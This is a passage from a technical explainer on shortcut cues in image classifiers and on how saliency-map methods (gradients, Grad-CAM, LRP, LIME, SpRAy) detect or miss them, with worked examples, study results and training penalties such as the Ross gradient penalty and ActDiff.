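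The vision encoder is at least partly responsible. When the researchers trained simple classifiers directly on an encoder's output, with no language model, recognition still fell by about 6 points without the cue, which is close to the gap for the complete Qwen2-VL.

### What architecture changes

Comparing models trained on ImageNet labels removes some of the differences in training. On CounterAnimal, ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/32 had almost the same accuracy on easy photographs (81.4% and 79.8%) and almost the same drop on hard ones (15.4 and 15.5 points). ConvNeXt models, which are convolutional, had the smallest drops, about 8 points, and the highest accuracy on the easy photographs. A model's overall accuracy therefore predicts its drop better than its design does.

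Patch size made a clearer difference. The number after the slash in a ViT's name is the width of its patches in pixels:

| Model | Drop on CounterAnimal (points) | Fall with distance on ImageNet-OOC1k (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 15.4 | 10.5 |
| ViT-B/32 | 15.5 | 14.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 10.0 | 8.8 |

The last column averages over distances defined by other classifiers, so that no model is tested on distances it defined itself. In both tests, the transformer with small patches did better than the ResNet, while the one with large patches did no better or worse. Moayeri and colleagues likewise found a lower RFS with 32-pixel patches. A larger patch is more likely to contain both object and background, which may make them harder to separate, though none of these studies tested that explanation.

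Transformers do have one advantage that appears to come from their design. Moayeri and colleagues replaced the backgrounds in RIVAL10 with plain grey. Adversarially trained ResNets and SimCLR lost the most accuracy, while transformers held up well. When the researchers trained new last layers on the grey pictures, so that those layers were familiar with the grey, only the transformers regained high accuracy. Their features for the object evidently survive when the background is removed, while a ResNet's are partly lost.

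## How saliency maps exposed a copyright tag and the snow behind wolves

The best-known cue that saliency maps have exposed is a copyright tag in the corner of horse photographs in a popular test collection, where it had gone unnoticed for years. Different methods of computing saliency maps can produce conflicting results for the same picture.

### How the maps are computed

The simplest map, the input gradient, shows how strongly a class score *F* responds to a small change in each pixel *x*<sub>i</sub>:

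$$G_i = \left|\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, point out that this can be zero for a feature that determined the score. A variation on their example shows how. Suppose a horse detector receives two numbers, *h* for how clearly a horse is visible and *t* for how clearly a tag is, and computes the score

$$F(h,t) = \min(1,\ h+t)$$

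If *h* and *t* are both 1, the score is 1. Making either the horse or the tag slightly fainter leaves *h* + *t* above 1, so the score doesn't change. Both gradients are therefore zero and the map is blank, even though removing both the horse and the tag would lower the score to 0.

Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline picture *x*′, usually a black one, and adds up the gradients on the way to the real picture:

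$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, *h* and *t* rise together from 0 to 1. Each gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the horse and the tag each get 0.5. The values always add up to the picture's score minus the baseline's, which is 1 here.

Occlusion covers one region *r* at a time and records how far the score falls:

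$$O_r = F(x) - F(x \text{ with } r \text{ covered})$$

Covering either the tag or the horse alone leaves the score at 1, so occlusion assigns 0 to both. It correctly shows that this picture would keep its label without the tag, but it misses cues that can substitute for each other. The score can also fall just because the network has never seen a picture with a patch missing. Sundararajan and colleagues raise this objection against altering pixels in general.

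Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, use the last convolutional layer of a CNN, whose units respond to things like object parts. The layer contains many coarse grids, or feature maps, of 14 × 14 cells in some networks. Grad-CAM gives each feature map *A*<sup>k</sup> a weight, which is the average gradient of the class score *y*<sup>c</sup> over its *Z* cells. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero:

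$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

If a feature map for hooves has weight 2 and one for wheels has weight −1, a cell where the hoof map is 3 and the wheel map is 1 gets 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5.

Grad-CAM maps are blurry but specific to a class. In a photograph of a dog and a cat, the "dog" map highlights the dog and the "cat" map highlights the cat. Selvaraju and colleagues altered such a photograph until the network assigned "airliner" a probability above 99.99%, and the "dog" and "cat" maps still highlighted the right animals. So a map can show where the evidence for a class is even when that evidence has almost no effect on the answer. Grad-CAM maps also match occlusion maps only loosely. Their average rank correlation was 0.25 over 2,510 pictures, though three other methods scored lower, at 0.17 to 0.22.

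Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the class score and divides it among the units of each layer in turn, back to the pixels. A unit *j* passes its share *R*<sub>j</sub> to the units that fed it, in proportion to their contributions *z*<sub>ij</sub>:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

For example, a unit with relevance 8 that received contributions of 3 and 1 passes back 6 and 2. In this basic form, the pixels' relevance values add up to the class score. Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP depends on a network's internal wiring, so two networks that give identical outputs for every picture can get different maps.

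Attention rollout is a method for transformers. Every layer *l* has a table *A*<sub>l</sub> of attention weights, which records how much each patch takes in from every other patch. Rollout averages this table over the layer's attention heads, mixes in the identity matrix *I* because patches also keep their own content, and multiplies the results across layers:

$$\hat{A}_l = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_l + I), \qquad R = \hat{A}_L\,\hat{A}_{L-1}\cdots\hat{A}_1$$

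The saliency map is the class token's row of *R*. If a grass patch supplies 20% of a cow patch in one mixed table, and the cow patch supplies 50% of the class token in the next, that route adds 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 to the grass patch's value in the map. The calculation doesn't use class scores, so the map is the same for "cow" and "camel" and can't show whether the grass raised or lowered either class's score.

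### The tag on the horse photographs

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was actually watching his trainer's reactions. The paper compares two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs with 20 object classes. One was a CNN pretrained on ImageNet. The other, which used the copyright tag, was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that isn't a deep network. It collects statistics about small edge patterns in several areas of the picture and computes a weighted sum of them.

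The test scores did not reveal a problem, since the Fisher vector classifier reached an average precision of 80.5% on horses and the CNN 81.6%. (Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks pictures with a horse above those without.) Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, noticed the difference by looking at LRP maps. The CNN's maps highlighted the horse, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the bottom-left corner, where there was a small copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried such a tag because they came from the same horse-themed website.

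Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the pictures to confirm that the Fisher vector classifier used the tag. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the classifier no longer detected a horse, while the CNN's output barely changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier detected a horse. Only the tag differed between the two versions of each picture, so the edits established that it caused the change, which the maps alone could not do.

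The edited examples show that the tag can determine the classifier's answer, but not how often it does. Results on the unedited test pictures suggest that the tag affected many of the Fisher vector classifier's answers. That classifier found a considerably larger share of the horses in pictures with a tag than in pictures without one, while the tag had little effect on the CNN.

However, such comparisons between groups of photographs can mislead about which cues a classifier uses. Both classifiers also did better on horses in pictures with a hurdle, but the horse's pose may explain the CNN's better results. Many of these pictures show a horse jumping towards the camera, and the CNN's maps highlighted the horse and the rider's knees instead of the hurdle. Painting out the hurdles would test more directly whether the classifiers relied on them.

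### Sorting the maps into groups

Looking at maps one by one is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar maps automatically. It computes an LRP map for every picture of a class, shrinks each map to a 20 × 20 grid and links it to the maps most like it. The links form a table *W*, with a 1 for each linked pair and 0 elsewhere. With *D* as the diagonal table that counts each map's links, the method then analyses

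$$L = D - W$$

The number of zero eigenvalues of *L* equals the number of completely separate groups. For example, four maps linked in two pairs give the eigenvalues 0, 0, 2 and 2. Real groups usually overlap a little, so the researchers looked for a few eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump. They used a rescaled version of *L* that makes classes of different sizes comparable.

The Fisher vector classifier's horse maps fell into four groups. One highlighted the horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other parts of the riding scene. The other two highlighted the tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide ones. Neither the photographs nor the CNN's maps formed these groups, so the groups reflected how the Fisher vector classifier used the pictures.

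The researchers already knew about the tag before SpRAy found it, but SpRAy also found something new in the CNN's maps for aeroplanes. The researchers had made the pictures square by repeating the pixels at the border, which often produced smooth blue bands above and below an aeroplane in the sky. One group of maps highlighted these bands. The researchers had missed this when they looked through maps for all 20 classes by hand.

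They again checked this by editing the images. Replacing the bands with random noise lowered the "aeroplane" score more than any other change they tried, while sky-blue bands lowered it much less. In pictures without an aeroplane, bands of a suitable plain colour raised the score.

### Wolves in snow

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) tested whether explanations help people notice that a classifier is bad. The researchers deliberately trained a bad one on 20 hand-picked photographs, in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. It was a linear classifier that used features from an early layer of a pretrained CNN. On 60 more pictures, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise. Because the researchers built in this flaw, the example is not evidence that normally trained networks confuse the two animals.

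The explanations came from LIME, a method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in the same paper. LIME divides a picture into patches of similar pixels, greys out random combinations of them and records the classifier's output *f* for each altered picture *z*. It then looks for a simple weighted sum of the patches, *g*, that best reproduces these outputs:

$$\min_g\ \sum_z \pi(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

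Here π(*z*) gives more weight to altered pictures that are closer to the original, and Ω(*g*) limits how many patches the explanation can use. Greying out combinations of patches helps detect cues that can substitute for each other. In the earlier example, a picture scores 1 if it shows the horse, the tag or both, and 0 if it shows neither. Fitting all four combinations with equal weight gives the horse and the tag 0.5 each, whereas occlusion gave them 0.

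Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course saw ten of the classifier's answers. Eight were correct, but the classifier had labelled a husky on snow "wolf" and a wolf without snow "husky". The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They answered again after seeing the same pictures with explanations.

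| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

All the students saw the explanations, so some of the change may come from seeing the pictures and hearing the questions a second time. The cue was also fairly easy to spot, since almost half the students named it without help.

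Selvaraju and colleagues used saliency maps to find and correct a gender bias in a CNN trained to distinguish doctors from nurses. They trained it on 250 pictures of each from an image search, and it reached 82% accuracy on test images. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the researchers then found that 78% of the doctors in the search results were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number of pictures per class the same, accuracy rose to 90% on a more balanced test set. This cue was on the person rather than in the background, but the maps again helped the researchers decide what to check in the training data.

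### Scoring a map against the object

If someone has outlined the object, a computer can score how well each map matches the outline. Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, in *Explanation Alignment*, average two such scores over a whole data set. Overlap, or intersection over union, compares the outlined region *H* with the most salient region *S*:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|H \cap S|}{|H \cup S|}$$

If the object covers 100 pixels, the salient region covers 80 and they share 60, the overlap is 60/120 = 0.5. The pointing game checks only whether the single most salient pixel is on the object. A network that uses just part of the object, such as an animal's face, can therefore score well on the pointing game despite low overlap, but one stray pixel affects the pointing game more.

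To test the scores, Bang and colleagues added a small coloured square to pictures of handwritten digits. They trained one network on pictures where the colour revealed the digit and another on pictures with random colours, then scored their input-gradient maps:

| | Trained on random colours | Trained on revealing colours |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when colour reveals the digit (%) | 98.1 | 99.6 |
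| Accuracy with random colours (%) | 98.1 | 46.1 |
| Overlap with the digit | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Top pixel on the digit (% of pictures) | 69.9 | 4.8 |
| Top pixel on the square (% of pictures) | 0.0 | 93.7 |

The scores clearly separate the two networks, but they are hard to interpret for one network alone. The square could not help the network trained on random colours, yet that network's top pixel missed the digit in 30% of pictures. The other network's top pixel was almost never on the digit, but the network still identified 46% of the digits correctly when the colours were random. It must have used the digit's shape to some extent, which a score based on one pixel mostly misses.

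Bach and colleagues use a third score, which compares the average relevance per pixel outside and inside the box around the object:

$$\mu = \frac{\text{average relevance outside the box}}{\text{average relevance inside the box}}$$

The Fisher vector classifier had especially high values for boats and aeroplanes because its maps highlighted water and sky. It classified a picture of a shipwreck on land as "aeroplane". The CNN's value for aeroplanes was low, although SpRAy later showed that the CNN used the blue bands. An average over a class can therefore hide a cue that matters in only some of the class's pictures.

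Sundararajan and colleagues raise a more basic problem. A low score can mean either that the model uses the background or that the saliency map is wrong. High scores can mislead too, as they did for the adversarially trained ResNets on RIVAL10.

### Pooling maps by what they highlight

SpRAy groups maps by where they are bright, so a watermark that appears in different corners would probably end up in several groups. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, instead pool maps by what they highlight. A segmentation model finds named parts of each picture, such as eyes, mane or watermark. The method then calculates the average saliency *A* of each part's pixels, where the mask *M* is 1 on the part and 0 elsewhere:

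$$\bar{a} = \frac{\sum_{x,y} M_{x,y}\,A_{x,y}}{\sum_{x,y} M_{x,y}}$$

It ranks the parts within each picture by this average and then averages the ranks over many pictures.

Hinns and Martens tried this on photographs in which each action has a typical setting, such as rock walls for climbing. They compared a network trained on these photographs with one also trained on photographs of the actions in other settings. For all three actions they examined, the second network's average saliency was higher for the person and generally lower for settings such as rock and water. But the person came first in only one of the six rankings.

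They also trained networks to tell horses from zebras, and put a watermark in a random corner of some of the zebra pictures. Once 15% of the zebra pictures had it, or about 7.5% of all training pictures, the pooled maps clearly showed its influence. Accuracy changed little until more than 25% of the zebra pictures had the watermark. At that point, the gap in accuracy between watermarked and clean test pictures was 3.6 percentage points. The gap eventually reached 50 points, when the network called every picture without a watermark a horse.

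The pooled maps therefore revealed the shortcut before it had much effect on accuracy. But Hinns and Martens knew what to look for, and included "watermark" in the list of twelve parts they gave the segmentation model to find.

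## Planted cues: can saliency maps find a shortcut nobody suspected?

Hinns and Martens already knew about the watermark that their pooled maps revealed. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested the harder case, in which the person checking a model doesn't know what to look for. Their example is an engineer who receives a finished network for detecting knee arthritis and is unaware that it relies on a hospital's tag on the X-rays.

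### Making sure the network uses the cue

The researchers used hand X-rays sorted by stage of bone development, knee X-rays sorted by severity of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They planted three cues: a text tag, a pair of vertical stripes and a blur over the background. Each cue appeared in the training images of only one class, such as hand X-rays of children just before puberty.

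A network might ignore a planted cue, so they measured its reliance directly. For a cue planted in class *j*, the spurious score of a network *f* is

$$\text{score} = P\big(f(x \text{ with cue}) = j \ \big|\ f(x) \neq j\big)$$

If a network puts 100 X-rays in classes other than *j*, and adding the tag moves 90 of them into *j*, the score is 0.9. Networks that scored above 0.85 counted as relying on the cue. "Normal" networks had to score below 0.1 for every cue and class.

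The researchers then computed maps with four methods: the input gradient, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and Guided Backprop. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the picture, and Guided Backprop discards negative values while tracing the gradient back through the network. The researchers compared the maps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical pictures. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

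| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Known-cue detection | Map from a cue-reliant network, on a picture with the cue, against an ideal map that marks only the cue |
| Cause for concern | Maps from a cue-reliant and a normal network, on pictures without the cue |
| False alarm | Maps from a cue-reliant and a normal network, on pictures with the cue |
| False alarm against the ideal | Map from a normal network, on a picture with the cue, against the ideal map |

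### The tag lights up either way

The next table shows how closely the maps matched the ideal map of the tag, for networks that used the tag and for normal ones.

| Method | Hands, tag used | Hands, tag not used | Dogs, tag used | Dogs, tag not used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
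| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the network used it. But on dog photographs they highlighted it about as much when the network did not use it, and the input gradient highlighted it slightly more in that case. So a bright tag on a map of a dog photograph is almost no evidence that the network relies on the tag. The results for stripes were similar.

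Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps showed no sign of the shortcut on pictures without the tag. Their numbers support this most clearly for Guided Backprop, whose maps for the two kinds of network had a similarity of 0.75 on hand X-rays. For the other methods the similarity was only 0.35 to 0.39, so the maps did differ. But the engineer has no clean copy of the network to compare with, and two normal networks could also produce different maps.

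A cue can cause errors even in pictures that don't contain it. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network trained with a planted patch often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep because there was no patch to highlight.

### Maps that hardly depend on the network

False alarms are easier to understand if a saliency map depends more on the picture than on the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested how much maps depend on the network by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working down. The input gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. Guided Backprop maps barely changed, even with every layer randomised. With integrated gradients, the pattern of positive and negative values broke down almost at once, but the outline of a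 bird stayed visible.

The researchers noticed that some maps looked like the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that involves no trained network. They explained the resemblance with a tiny network that slides one 3-by-3 filter *w* over the picture and adds up the positive results. Its gradient at a pixel is

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\; w_{kl}$$

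Here *a* is 1 where the filter's result is positive and 0 elsewhere. In an even patch of sky, all nine values of *a* are the same, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge the values differ, so the edge stands out even if the weights are random.

Later papers disputed how much the randomisation test proves. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that when a picture contains one central object, even an untrained network may respond mainly to it. They therefore placed two pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and made the label depend only on the espresso. Guided Backprop highlighted both pictures for an untrained network but only the espresso for a trained one.

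Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) show in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the randomisation test also rewards useless maps. Random noise is different every time, so it gets nearly the best possible score. A faithful map should keep some of its structure when the upper layers are randomised, because a region that the lower layers ignore still cannot affect the output. When they blurred parts of the picture and measured how the output changed, Guided Backprop did better than the input gradient. The randomisation test is therefore a poor way to rank methods, but it still gives good reason to distrust a map that looks the same for trained and untrained networks.

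### Objects that a network has no use for

Comparing two trained networks avoids the problems with random weights. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted ten kinds of object into ten kinds of scene, making 1,000 pictures of each combination. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. The scene network's accuracy rose from 94.0% to 95.5% when they removed the objects, so the objects did not help it.

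A good method should give the object much more weight in the first network than in the second. With *G* as the average saliency of the object's pixels, the contrast is

$$\text{contrast} = G(f_{\text{object}}) - G(f_{\text{scene}})$$

Grad-CAM had the largest contrast between the two networks of the saliency methods, while Guided Backprop gave similar maps for both. Yang and Kim also altered a picture of a dog until adding it to a scene left the network's scores almost unchanged. Most methods, except Grad-CAM and the input gradient, still gave the area where the dog was added much more weight than before in over 80% of pictures.

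Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, ran a similar test with a translucent watermark on photographs of cats and dogs. They trained one group of CNNs with the watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, a second with it on half of each, and a third without it. The first group clearly used the watermark, since its score for separating cats from dogs (0.5 is chance) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the label.

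The maps barely reflected this. In all three groups, the watermarked area received roughly twice the average importance. The watermark's presence in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that area's importance, depending on the method, while whether it had been informative or merely common in training explained 2% or 3%. However, the researchers ignored whether saliency values were positive or negative, and the randomisation tests suggest that these signs can carry information about the network.

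Clark and colleagues question whether the copyright tag example shows that LRP can detect shortcuts, since a bright tag may attract saliency even if the classifier doesn't use it. Lapuschkin and colleagues did show that the horse classifier relied on the tag, because removing it changed the classifier's answer. Visual prominence also can't fully explain their maps, since the CNN's maps highlighted the horse in the same photographs.

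### Why a blur is harder to find than a tag

With blur as the planted cue, the saliency maps produced misses as well as false alarms. For networks that relied on the blur, the maps' similarity to the ideal was only 0.13 to 0.21 on hand X-rays and 0.29 to 0.35 on dogs. An appendix table gives much higher figures for hands, 0.49 to 0.92, but the paper's conclusions match the lower ones.

A saliency map gives each location a number, but sharpness is a property of a whole area. The ideal map for the blurred background marks everything outside the hand or dog. A viewer would probably conclude from that map that the network uses the scenery, when it uses the lack of sharp detail. Blurring also removes edges, which several of these methods tend to highlight.

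A large cue makes the problem worse because its score is spread over more pixels. Suppose a method divides a class score of 10 among the pixels. A tag of 500 pixels that received the entire score would average 0.02 per pixel, while a blurred background of 50,000 pixels would average 0.0002 and look a hundred times fainter on the same colour scale.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, 2021) found that other methods struggle too. They randomly gave each bird photograph one of two labels, then altered all the photographs with one label, for instance by blurring part of each or shifting its colours. Only the alteration predicted the label, so any network with over 95% accuracy had to be using it. The best method, SHAP, estimates how much each part of a picture contributes to the prediction across many combinations of parts. When the altered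 region covered 40% of the picture, SHAP put 69% of its saliency there, compared with 40% for a random map.

### What people did with the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate how likely they were to recommend each dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned only one of two groups about possible spurious cues. Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps, while others saw the most influential training images or scores from TCAV, which measures how strongly a class responds to a concept the user has chosen, such as "tag". The table gives median ratings.

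| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Cue-reliant model, no warning | Cue-reliant model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The maps made people more cautious about the cue-reliant model, but lowered the median rating only to the middle of the scale. A warning did not lower it further. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV scores tended to reject the model, and TCAV can test only concepts that someone has thought to name.

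### A signal that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tested whether saliency maps contain evidence that people miss. They used simple computer-generated shapes and three cues: a small square, a stripe, and noise over the whole picture. For each cue, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They then trained a separate classifier to distinguish the two groups using saliency maps from 70 networks in each, and tested it on the remaining 30 in each. The explainer divergence score is this classifier's accuracy, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

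The idea comes from information theory. If the classifier is as good as possible, its average loss in bits is

$$\text{loss} \approx 1 - D_{JS}$$

*D*<sub>JS</sub>, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if the two kinds of network produce the same distribution of maps and 1 if the distributions don't overlap. Real classifiers rarely get close enough to the optimum for this to hold, so the researchers report accuracy instead.

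| Cue | Score on flat shapes | Score on 3D shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.99 |

These scores are for integrated gradients. On the 3D shapes, the classifier was almost always right even for pictures from other classes that did not contain the cue. The researchers could see nothing in those maps to reveal that the network relied on the cue.

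Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the earlier similarity measures. In a test with artificial maps, pure noise scored 0.965 on known-cue detection, while perfect maps scored 1.000. Adebayo and colleagues had found a similarity near zero between random images, so the meaning of an SSIM score evidently depends on the kind of image and its scaling.

The reply shows that the maps contain a signal, but the classifier was trained using 140 networks already sorted by whether they relied on the supposedly unknown cue. An engineer who could produce those networks would already suspect the cue and could test for it directly.

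Other researchers look for patterns across many maps without such examples. Achara, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, use correlations between maps to locate possible shortcuts, partly because networks can predict a patient's sex from X-ray features that people can't see. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) groups recurring spatial patterns, then masks the suspicious regions or suppresses the corresponding features inside the network.

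### Birds on sky, dogs in bamboo

Backgrounds are larger than tags and often have visible structure, so maps might reveal them more clearly than a blur. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a CNN on birds pasted onto sky and dogs pasted onto bamboo forest. When shown the backgrounds alone, it classified 97% of them as the animal that had appeared there in training. The maps emphasised the background. But when 54 people judged dog-breed models with a similar flaw, their median rating was 2 or 3 out of 5, depending on the type of map. Most said the map had not highlighted what they expected, yet they did not clearly reject the model.

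Zhou and colleagues object that the correct map for the bird-and-dog network is unknown. They trained a network on the same data and found that it was accurate on the animals alone and on the backgrounds alone. A map that highlights the animal could therefore identify one sufficient cue but miss the other. People may also be too lenient with maps that include some background. In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) found that people more readily accept a map that extends past an object's edges than one that covers too little of the object.

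A saliency map can therefore suggest that a particular background is worth testing, but it can't show how much the classifier's answer depends on that background. A map concentrated on the object doesn't rule out background reliance either. If someone already suspects a visible cue, Adebayo and colleagues recommend taking pictures that contain it and computing saliency maps for the class the cue is linked to. Because of the false alarms, the result still has to be checked by changing the cue while keeping the object the same.

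## Penalising reliance on pixels outside the marked region

Saliency maps are poor at finding a cue that nobody suspects. But if someone has marked where the relevant evidence is, training can push the map towards that area. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) introduced a simple way to do this, which later papers often use or compare against.

### The gradient penalty

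For each training image, a person marks the pixels that should not matter. The network then minimises

$$L = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk} + \lambda_1\sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat{y}_{nk}\Big)^2 + \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong labels, where *y*<sub>nk</sub> is 1 if *k* is the correct class for image *n* and *ŷ*<sub>nk</sub> is the probability the network gives that class. In the second term, *A*<sub>nd</sub> is 1 if pixel *d* is irrelevant and 0 otherwise, so the term grows when small changes to irrelevant pixels would change the output. The third term penalises large weights *θ*, and *λ*<sub>1</sub> and *λ*<sub>2</sub> set the strength of the second and third terms.

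The logarithm keeps the penalty active when the network is confident. With two classes, let *z* be the difference between their scores and *p* the probability of one of them. The gradient in the second term is (1 − 2*p*) times the gradient of *z*, while the gradient of the probability itself is *p*(1 − *p*) times the gradient of *z*. At *p* = 0.99, these factors are −0.98 and about 0.01, so a penalty on the gradient of the probability would almost vanish.

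The penalty still measures only the effect of small changes to pixels. In the earlier example of a horse detector that needs either a horse or a copyright tag, the gradients for the horse and the tag are zero when both are clearly visible. The penalty is then zero too, although the tag alone would be enough for the detector to answer "horse".

Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In the training images the shade of the square reveals the digit, but in the test images it is random. A small network that scored 96% on ordinary digits scored 55% on this test. When the squares were marked as irrelevant, its accuracy returned to its level on ordinary digits.

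Choosing *λ*<sub>1</sub> by validation accuracy can fail, because the validation images may contain the same misleading cue. Ross and colleagues instead recommend making the label term and the gradient term roughly equal in size. Being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but a much larger penalty reduced the network's accuracy to chance.

The penalty does not stop a classifier from relying on a misleading cue on the object itself. *Learning to Look* (Yang, Bhusal and Rastogi, 2025) reports that training with the penalty gave 99.0% accuracy on Decoy MNIST but 0.1% on ColoredMNIST, the same as standard training. In ColoredMNIST, each digit has its own colour in training, and the colours are reversed in testing.

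### Six ways to train with the same masks

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested whether moving a network's saliency map onto the right region goes together with better accuracy when a misleading cue changes. They trained a ResNet-18 in six ways:

| Method | What it does during training |
|---|---|
| Standard training | Uses only images and labels |
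| Masked | Shuffles the pixels outside the marked region |
| Ross penalty | Penalises gradients of the log probabilities outside the region |
| GradMask | Penalises gradients of the difference between the two class scores outside the region |
| ActDiff | Penalises differences between the network's representations of the full and the shuffled image |
| Adversarial | Trains a second network to tell those representations apart, and the main network to fool it |

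ActDiff, which the paper introduces, doesn't use a saliency map. Its loss is

$$L = L_{\text{labels}} + \lambda\,\lVert o(x_{\text{masked}}) - o(x)\rVert_2$$

Here *o* is the list of numbers the network computes for an image shortly before its answer. If shuffling the background leaves this list unchanged, the arrangement of the background pixels cannot affect the answer. All six networks receive complete, unshuffled images at test time.

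### Counting crosses

In the synthetic task, the network has to tell whether an image contains one cross or two. Every image also contains a small box. In the training images, the box is at the bottom left if there is one cross and at the bottom right if there are two. In the test images, these positions are swapped.

The researchers measured performance with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen image of one class gets a higher score for that class than a randomly chosen image of the other. Guessing gives 0.5, and a network that relies entirely on the box gets 0. To measure map overlap, they selected as many of the most salient pixels as the marked region contains, then computed the intersection over union of the two sets of pixels.

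With standard training, the AUC quickly fell to 0. The masked, ActDiff and adversarial networks learned to count crosses, although the adversarial one had more difficulty. GradMask and the Ross penalty kept the network from relying fully on the box, but training was unstable and never reached the best possible score. Across all training runs, networks with higher overlap tended to have a higher AUC.

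Masked training was a partial exception, because the network classified the images well but its maps still highlighted the box. The network had never seen an intact box during training, so it could not have learned which class the box's position indicated.

### Hearts and lungs on X-rays

The medical tasks used real chest X-rays. For the enlarged-heart task, the researchers combined images from two sources. In training, 90% of patients with the condition came from one source and 90% of those without it came from the other, and the test set reversed this. The marked region was a circle that left out the edges of the image, where the sources clearly differed.

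For pneumonia, the misleading cue was whether the X-rays passed through the chest from front to back or back to front. This cue was linked to the disease in 90% of training cases, and the link was again reversed in testing. Experts had marked the regions by drawing boxes around signs of pneumonia.

The table gives average results from ten training runs. The overlap is for maps made with integrated gradients.

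| Method | Heart, AUC | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| Ross penalty | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |

Standard training reached 0.93 on the heart task and 0.76 on the pneumonia task when the training data did not link the disease to the source or the direction. With the misleading link, no method came close to 0.93 on the heart task.

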